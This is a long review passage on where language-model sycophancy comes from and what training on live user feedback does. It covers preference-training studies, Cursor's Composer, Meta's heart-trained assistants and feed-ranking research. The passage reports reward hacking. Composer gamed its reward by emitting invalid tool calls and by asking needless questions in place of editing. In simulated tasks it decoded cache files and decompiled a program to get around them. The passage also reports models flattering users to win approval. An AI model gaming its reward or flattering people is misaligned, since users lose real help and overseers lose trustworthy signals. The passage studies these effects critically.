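Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people, and reward models trained on their choices, often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. Many researchers concluded that preference training was the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) by measuring sycophancy at each stage of training in three models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses immediately before and after preference training.

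| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Echoes the user's opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons (by 4.2 points on average), fell in four, and stayed the same in one. Across all nine, it rose by an average of about 0.3 points.

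The earlier imitation stage had a larger effect on two of the tests, raising the average score for protecting the user's self-image from 47% to 78% and the score for echoing opinions from 72% to 85%. One of the biggest later increases also came from training that didn't use human approval. OLMo 3's score for echoing opinions rose by another 11.7 points after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

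Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy probably comes more from developers' choice of training data than from users' preferences. The comparison undermines the idea that sycophancy starts with preference training. But developers often use existing models to write the responses that a new model imitates. If preference training made those older models more sycophantic, the new model could inherit that sycophancy at the imitation stage.

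Part of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its confidence. They measure the model's lead for its own answer as

lead = log(p_own / p_suggested)

where the two probabilities are those the model gives to its own answer and to the one the user suggests. If these are 80% and 10%, the lead is about 2.1, and the user's claim must reduce it by at least that much to win. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore make it switch less often, even if the claim moves it just as far.

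One study used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of models from five families. Before post-training, every model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's opinion than to an unreliable source's. But when the user simply objected to an answer, models without post-training mostly kept it, while every post-trained version gave up its answers more often than its own starting model did at the same level of confidence. This was true even of versions trained by imitation but not on preferences, so imitation training alone can produce the behavior.

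Yang and colleagues had found the opposite for that kind of sycophancy, with untrained models abandoning correct answers more often than trained ones. However, their simulated users gave reasons and cited sources when they objected, and another model judged the written replies. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the model's answer directly from its probabilities. They also cite a 2026 study that found that this behavior grew mainly during preference training, so the question isn't settled.

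These results are consistent with Williams and colleagues' simulation, which trained repeatedly on new ratings that strongly favored harmful replies. General preference data, by contrast, covers many requests where agreeing with the user hardly matters. The mixed results also fit Shapira and colleagues' theory that preference training can raise or lower sycophancy.

### What real people's choices reward

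In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets of people's choices between answers. They used a model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 points among crowdworkers hired to choose the more helpful answer, and 1.5 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values in five countries.

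Much of this preference is harmless because the user was right, but it is worrying when the user was wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the gap in favor of agreement on Chatbot Arena grew to 23.4 points. In the five-country dataset, the gap was 2.3 points against agreement, so training on those choices would slightly discourage it. The Chatbot Arena result is more relevant to companies that train on ratings because its voters judge answers to their own requests, much as a product's users do. The researchers analyzed these choices but did not train a model on them.

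They ran a training experiment with an AI judge in place of human raters. They looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 of them. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 steps of training on Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge favored these values and 36.9% when it favored their opposites. With a neutral judge, it was 37.9%.

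The gap grew steadily, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at the end, and might have widened further. But the researchers chose the values to produce an effect. When they picked 20 others at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that when a judge replaces users, well-meant instructions can bring back the same problem, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

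Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that models can treat users differently without new training on ratings. They tested 14 models from several companies by placing a short profile of the user before a message designed to invite undeserved agreement. With the profile, all 14 agreed inappropriately more often, by 7 points on average, while another person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, which suggests that developers can do a lot to limit this effect. Models already adjust their agreement to what they know about a user, and training in the therapy experiment relied on that ability. The profiles were synthetic and the messages were deliberately provocative, so rates in ordinary use probably differ.

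The largest experiment with real feedback is by Han and colleagues, who trained a 70-billion-parameter model to earn hearts from users of Meta's assistant. As they raised the weight on predicted hearts from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.3, helpfulness fell with each increase, while safety fell by a similar amount at both higher weights. In a live trial, hearts rose by 9.7% at the 0.1 weight and 28% at 0.3. When training put too much emphasis on hearts, the model learned to repeat warm goodbyes, which users liked. Nie and colleagues found a similar bias toward flattery in their models for predicting thumbs-up ratings.

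At the lower weight, helpfulness fell only slightly. Han and colleagues considered this version a good balance, and it is the best evidence here that a modest amount of training on real reactions can please users with little loss of helpfulness. But they judged the balance by average scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and harm to 2% of users might not show up in those averages.

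## What do products that train continuously on live use show?

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains its programming agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Composer reads a project's files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Its feedback comes from people trying to finish their work, whereas in the experiments with simulated users, researchers decided in advance which behavior would earn good ratings. Cursor's training still went wrong in at least two ways.

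### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer learns most of its skills before live training begins. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks. A simulation can copy a user's computer fairly well, but not the user, who may make a vague request or reject a working solution as too complicated. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give this as the main reason to train on live use as well.

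Each round starts with a checkpoint that is already serving users. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from users' sessions, turns their responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's internal settings. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which draws on its own engineers' coding sessions. If the scores haven't dropped significantly, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts the next round from it.

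Cursor has not published the reward. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output. Cursor does describe two ways it judges the agent's work. It tracks the "keep rate," the share of the agent's changes still in the user's code after fixed intervals, and it has a language model read the user's next message. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error report probably wasn't.

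Live training has some disadvantages. In a simulation, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. A real user sees only one attempt, so the signal is noisier and each update needs a lot of data. A bad attempt also annoys a customer. Cassano pointed out that a model has to be good before live training can start, because people won't use a bad one and so won't supply feedback.

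### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit as she types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

average reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

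Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if p is above 25%, and training teaches the model to show nothing otherwise. The real reward is more complicated, but the result was similar. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

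The training method estimates which small change to the model would raise its average reward, and the estimate holds only for the model that produced the data. Suppose a checkpoint rarely asks questions, and users welcome the few it asks because their requests were unclear. Training makes questions more common, until a later checkpoint also asks about clear requests and annoys users. Training on the old checkpoint's data would still increase the number of questions, because that annoyance appears only in the new checkpoint's data. Cursor therefore tries to train each checkpoint on its own sessions. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

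Nie and colleagues measured the benefit of fresh data in Meta's chat characters. They trained the same starting model in two ways, using conversations with either the latest version or earlier versions. In a live test, training on the latest conversations led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on the earlier ones. Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on that month's batch, but only 57.2% on October's. Guessing would score 50%.

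But a fast loop also gives people less time to notice drift. In the earlier moving-reference example, 100 rounds of weekly updates took almost two years. At one round every five hours, they would take three weeks. Real rounds probably move a model less than the example assumes. Jackson and colleagues don't mention a reference model in their account of Composer, so outsiders can't tell how far the live version may move from the one Cursor first released.

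### What the A/B tests found

Cursor tested live training of Composer 1.5 with users who let the editor choose their model. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes and 80 of every 100 edits remained before, about 82 would have remained afterwards.

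These are modest, believable gains, but Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, number of users or margins of error. The training also apparently rewarded something close to kept edits and satisfied replies, so the test shows that training raised what it targeted, but is weaker evidence that the software improved. Latency is more independent of what was rewarded, but the change in latency might explain part of the other gains. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues found in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) that adding one second of delay to a chat app shortened conversations by 3%.

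A newer example has the same limitation. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and retrains daily with clicks as the reward. In a ten-day A/B test, the daily updates raised the click rate. A separate 30-day test found 10.3% more orders and a 3.7% rise in seven-day retention, but it evaluated the whole system, so it can't show how much the daily training contributed.

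### Two ways to avoid a penalty

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, an instruction in an exact format that other software carries out. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer was never penalized for making one. On tasks that Composer was likely to fail, attempts with valid calls usually were penalized, and each penalty made valid attempts at those tasks less likely. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 100%, so outputs that weren't penalized, including invalid calls, became more likely.

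Jackson and colleagues say Composer "figured out" this trick, but the arithmetic could produce it without the model planning it. They fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures. They don't explain how they noticed the problem.

In the other failure, Composer could avoid any chance of a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Tab's simplified reward also favors withholding a risky edit, since one with a 20% chance of acceptance earns −0.05 on average and showing nothing earns 0. That is the right incentive for Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But an agent asked to fix a bug leaves it unfixed when it asks an unnecessary question instead.

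Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions about ambiguous requests. But no matter how many questions the model asked, the reward never went back to favoring editing. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Engineers noticed the decline while monitoring Composer and changed the reward to stabilize its behavior, though they don't say how.

Both repairs were corrections, because they changed the reward but not the intended goal. For the second, people at Cursor also had to decide how often a good agent should stop to ask questions, because the reward built from users' responses did not determine this.

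Changing the reward isn't always enough to prevent unwanted behavior. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, so it couldn't reward their use. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because a chat model copies the style of the conversation so far. The team also had to clean up the conversations in the training data.

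### Do live users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking but makes the hacking harder to get away with. The model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects or scores data. But while a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, real users notice that their work isn't done, so each attempted hack, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report."

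They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, then raising it improves the model by definition. That is true, but in both of Composer's failures the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users may well have been annoyed by broken tool calls and needless questions, but the training either discarded those examples or failed to penalize them. Engineers noticed the decline in editing because they were monitoring something besides the reward.

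The same kind of monitoring works in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, it found and decoded a leftover cache file to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools, before any user was involved.

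Live users are still a valuable extra check, particularly when failures appear quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough for a program to crash or a user to see that the wrong button has moved. It may take months for anyone to notice a security hole, or a duplicated function that somebody later forgets to update. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 code submissions written by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and notes that quality could gradually decline even when the acceptance rate is high. Measuring the keep rate over longer periods would catch some of this decline, but code can also survive because nobody has looked at it.

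The delay will probably grow as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in every few hours or less often, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because people would be judging finished work. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was shortening its loop for now but would eventually have to lengthen it again.

All this evidence about Composer's live training comes from Cursor, the company that sells it. Cursor deserves credit for publishing two failures, but it presents them partly as proof that its method corrects itself, and it can report only the hacks it noticed. A hack that raised the reward without changing the editing rate or bothering users within the hour would look like an improvement.

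### When users reward the hack

Conversation is a harder test of Cursor's argument because a flattering or evasive answer doesn't fail visibly, as broken code can. ChatGPT's flattering update did well in its A/B test. Han and colleagues' live trial of assistants trained on users' heart reactions is more transparent. It compared three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and each version answered at least a million requests.

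| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave about one heart per thousand replies, so the 28% gain means roughly 280 extra hearts per million replies. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if every request were independent, but one person may send many, so the true margins are probably wider. The 28% gain would very likely still be statistically significant with wider margins, but the 9.7% gain might not be, since its 95% interval already ran from about 0.7% to 18.7%.

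The version with the highest weight on hearts replied to gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Live users did not reliably expose this reward hacking, since hearts rose most in the version where it was worst. The researchers found the problem by reading the replies.

The goodbyes account for little of the gain. They receive hearts at twice the average rate, but increasing their share by 2.1 percentage points would raise hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone throughout. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may well want warmth. But hearts don't measure whether a warmer reply was also less useful, and the fall in helpfulness scores suggests some were.

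In another Meta product, live users did expose a failure. Nie and colleagues released eight versions of their chat characters between August 2024 and April 2025, and all but version 12 increased engagement. On users' conversations, version 12's answers beat the previous version's in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Yet engagement breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. On internal conversations, version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons. The team concluded that it had optimized too hard against the reward model, and now aims to keep the win rate below 65%. The next three versions increased engagement again.

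This is good evidence that a live test can catch a reward model's mistakes. But it caught this one because users engaged less, and engagement was the company's goal. The team considered emoji use excessive in version 12, but it had also spiked in version 11, and that version raised engagement depth by 18.2%. If a live test measures only engagement, a model that raises engagement will pass even if it has habits that the developers would reject on reflection.

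An older trial shows that even two measures of engagement can give different results. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues ran the trial on a Chai Research app in which chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They left the chatbot unchanged but used a small reward model to choose which of its candidate replies to send. For 30 days, they compared three such reward models with no reward model, using a separate group of new users for each.

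| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. A company choosing among the three by conversation length after a day would have picked the worst one for its long-term goal. The paper's summary suggests that a 70% increase in conversation length leads to a 30% increase in retention, but the version that achieved the 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%. Each retention figure also has a margin of about 4.5 points, so it is unclear whether predicting both events was really better than predicting only that the user wouldn't ask for a different reply.

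Irvine and colleagues treated retention as a sign that people enjoyed the app. People may also return because they have come to depend on it, and the researchers collected no data in the trial that could distinguish enjoyment from dependence.

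## Does the system change the users whose feedback trains it?

If Chai's users came back because they had grown dependent on its chatbots, the product had changed the people whose behavior the company was measuring. The earlier examples of drift left out this effect by holding users' tastes fixed, but real users adapt to the products they use.

Suppose the meal-kit founder spends six months with an assistant that praises everything she writes. She may come to want encouragement more than criticism, believe that her plans are sounder than they are, or expect every review to open with a compliment. When a new version opens its review with her $2 loss, she presses thumbs down, and the company trains on her rating. She might have given the same review a thumbs up six months earlier. The influence can also be good. If an assistant taught her to check her margins, empty praise would please her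 less, and her ratings would push the next version toward candor.

### Stable but not best

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Machine learning theory usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) instead, where θ stands for the model's settings, because the data depend on which model is in use. They judge a model by its performative risk, which is its average error on the data that it gives rise to itself:

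performative risk of θ = average error of θ on data from D(θ)

Retraining minimizes something slightly different. It fits the next model to data that the current model produced:

next θ = the settings with the lowest average error on data from D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it returns the same model, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. These can be different models because each round of retraining treats the latest data as fixed and ignores how the next model will change it.

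The following example uses the same mathematics as one of theirs about a biased coin. Half the users of a video feed are fans of political videos and half are not. Without any influence from the feed, fans would click on 70% of the political videos they see, and the others on 30%. The feed shows more of these videos to people with high predicted click rates, which strengthens the habit:

fans' actual rate = 70% + 0.2 × (predicted rate − 50%)

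The others' rate falls by the same amount. Each new model predicts the rates that the previous one produced.

| Model | Predicted rate for fans | Actual rate for fans | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Second | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Third | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The predictions settle at 75%, where they match fans' behavior exactly. The team could not learn from these data alone that the feed had added five percentage points.

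By overestimating fans' clicks, the optimal (most accurate) model drives the two groups further apart and makes both easier to predict. Retraining would move away from this model, because the next one would predict the actual 76.7%. The optimal model also influences users more than any other model in the table, so a company that left the stable point in search of lower error would increase its influence on users.

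In general, let μ be the fans' natural distance from 50% and ε the strength of the influence (both 0.2 here). The stable prediction is then μ/(1 − ε) above 50%, and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε) above 50%. The two are equal only when ε is zero.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Stable models are then close to optimal ones. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Large language models don't meet the condition on shape, so the theorem illustrates what can happen but can't be used to predict what ChatGPT will do.

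Later work relaxes the conditions for stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to mixtures, where a company picks at random among several models. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a recent result on stable mixtures holds without restrictions on how the data respond to the model. This makes stability easier to reach, but it doesn't make stability more desirable.

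The original framework assumes, unrealistically for people, that the same model will produce the same data whenever a company deploys it. Under this assumption, users can react to the current model but can't carry over habits from the last one. But people who had grown attached to GPT-4o presumably judged GPT-5 differently from people who had never used either model.

### Which of a user's preferences should count?

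Performative prediction describes how data change, but not whether the change is good for anyone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies that question with a model in which a system's actions can change how a person evaluates its later actions.

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it converts him, so he scores each later one +100. His scores total +100 after three rounds, so training that maximizes their sum will favor converting him, even though at the start he would have wanted never to see such material.

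A developer could judge the system by the preferences Bob had at the start. This respects what he asked for and removes the system's direct reward for changing his mind. It would suit the founder if she had said in January that she wanted blunt criticism. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, a system that served them would keep him one, even if he later began to doubt. This standard also doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence. In another of the examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would talk him into that life and keep him there.

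Judging by later preferences has the advantage of hindsight. After a year in business, the founder knows much better which advice helped her. But this standard also rewards a system for changing the preferences it will be judged by. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. It learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does, and she ends up contentedly eating fast food. They consider standard training on human feedback similar to judging by later preferences, since people rate an answer after it could have persuaded them.

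A third possibility is to use the preferences a person would endorse given the relevant facts and time to reflect. This standard comes closest to what people mean by acting in someone's interests, and it could permit teaching the founder about margins while ruling out flattery. However, nobody can observe these preferences directly, so somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and what counts as reflection, and a developer could easily mistake its own opinions for the user's considered ones. Even if the developer identifies these preferences correctly, pursuing them can still change the person, as it changed the poet.

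Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI system, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

They also examined how far ahead a system should optimize. A system that optimizes only for the next response can't learn a manipulation that takes ten steps, but it can learn clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and reduces the user's trust later. It would have to look further ahead to account for that loss. Asking users for new feedback doesn't necessarily help either. Once Bob has been converted, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and a reward model retrained on his new answers will correctly predict that he likes them.

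Endorsement on reflection seems the best of these to aim for, but developers will have to infer it from what users say at different times. When a user's earlier and later preferences conflict, the reason for the change matters. The founder may have learned something about her business or merely become used to praise, and her latest thumbs down looks the same either way.

### What happened when feeds changed their targets

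Social media companies have trained on users' reactions for much longer than chatbot developers have, and they have repeatedly changed which reactions they aim for. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time in 2012, because optimizing for clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2018, Facebook began to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, such as comments and replies among friends. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 on internal Facebook documents warning that publishers and political parties had responded by changing their posts to provoke outrage, which performed well under the new system.

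More recently, companies have added surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matched their interests. According to the survey, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rules identified as matching someone's interests actually did. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. Meta weighted the answers to correct for people who ignored the survey, and used the model's predictions as one input to its ranking. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

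The survey improves on counting likes because it asks people what they think. But the feed helped form the interests the survey asks about, and people who regret an interest can still truthfully report a match. Meta also continued to judge the change by retention and engagement, so the trial doesn't show what Meta would have done if better survey answers had meant less use.

An audit of Twitter (now X) found that what users engage with can differ from what they say they prefer. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) had 806 users rate the first ten posts the ranking algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The posts chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by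 0.24). Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 lower than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform.

The researchers then simulated a feed of the posts that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can therefore reinforce what they already believe. The simulation chose from only about 20 posts per user, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so a platform with more posts to choose from might do better.

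### Do feeds change what people think?

The audit measured reactions to single posts. Studies of lasting attitudes have found smaller effects, and often none. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes or polarization, even though they saw different content and used the platforms less.

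In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had used the chronological feed before the study, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on some current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Among people who already used the ranked feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected party loyalty or polarization, measured by how people felt about the two parties.

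The difference seems to come partly from whom people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching it off. The original theory of performative prediction leaves out this kind of lasting influence, in which the same chronological feed produces different results depending on what its user saw before. An experiment that only turns a system off can therefore miss an effect the system has already had. But the people who changed their views were among the 24% of the sample who had deliberately avoided the default feed, so others might have responded differently.

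Other researchers have changed the ranking itself. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X. Showing people more or fewer posts with antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility moved their feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a larger trial that altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The new rankings reduced polarization by only 0.03 standard deviations on average and had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Daily use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X.

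Together, these experiments suggest that feed rankings are unlikely to transform people's politics quickly. Small shifts could still matter across millions of users or if they accumulate over years, but most of the trials were too short to show whether they accumulate. The trials also changed the feed only for scattered individuals, so they couldn't detect effects that arise when everyone who posts adapts to the same ranking.

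### Do people prefer assistants that agree with them?

Chatbots can influence users more directly than feeds because they respond to each person's own situation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who were endorsed felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would return.

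In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced their judgment just as much, so a label warning users that advice is from an AI would probably not prevent this influence.

These results are strong, but they only compare approval with disapproval. The researchers had no group that went without AI advice. They also had no neutral assistant, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite. The researchers measured what people intended to do about a conflict but didn't follow up on whether anyone apologized.

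In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include a group without AI advice, and they reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. More than 80% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted the opposite.

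The researchers attribute this to the chatbot still passing on useful information and to users allowing for a bias they were accustomed to. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual, opinions converged less, though they still didn't move further apart than they had without AI. Both studies can be right, because a portfolio has facts that even a flattering adviser may mention, while an adviser who hears one side of a quarrel has little information to offset the flattery.

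The two studies also differ on what users reward. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps reconcile this with Cheng and colleagues' results. It compares an ordinary assistant with two more sycophantic versions and an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When simulated users kept challenging each version's answers on a test of truthfulness, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

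Nearly 400 people then used one of the four assistants to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the objective assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate the sycophantic ones significantly higher than the ordinary one. Which assistant they used had no detectable effect on how often they changed their opinions or on the quality of their final emails. Each assistant had only about 50 users per task, so the study could easily have missed small differences.

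If these results hold for real products, training on approval may not make assistants ever more flattering, because current assistants may already flatter about as much as most people like. But a developer that tried to make its assistant more candid would get lower ratings, at least if the candor seemed disrespectful.

### What changes after weeks of use

A single conversation can't show whether people's reactions shift as they get used to an assistant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or had no assistant.

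By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small, and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. People with the sycophantic assistant didn't spend less time with others, and the researchers found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well participants felt other people understood them.

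Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant as the weeks passed, although its instructions stayed the same and it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. The neutral assistant's users also felt more understood over time, but the increase was smaller. Most other reactions, such as how people felt after a conversation, stayed flat or declined slightly. So at least one reaction that a company might train on can rise without any improvement in the product, and can rise faster when the assistant is more flattering.

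In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the assistant they most wanted to continue with. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to praise its objectivity.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not retrain an assistant on these reactions, nor did the researchers in the other sycophancy experiments described here. A direct test would train one copy of a model on ratings from newcomers and another on ratings from people who had spent weeks with a flattering assistant, then compare how candid the two copies became. Williams and colleagues couldn't test this with their simulated users, because they had fixed in advance what would please those users.

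### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

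People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the four-week study, spent less time with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use. This held after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and scores on the same measures early in the study. But they did not randomly assign people to use it more or less. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier and then used ChatGPT more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly during the study, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

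The random assignment does show that design affects use. People assigned the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. At equal amounts of use, the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though these advantages faded among heavy users. The comparison at equal use is not fully randomized, because the voices also changed how long people talked.

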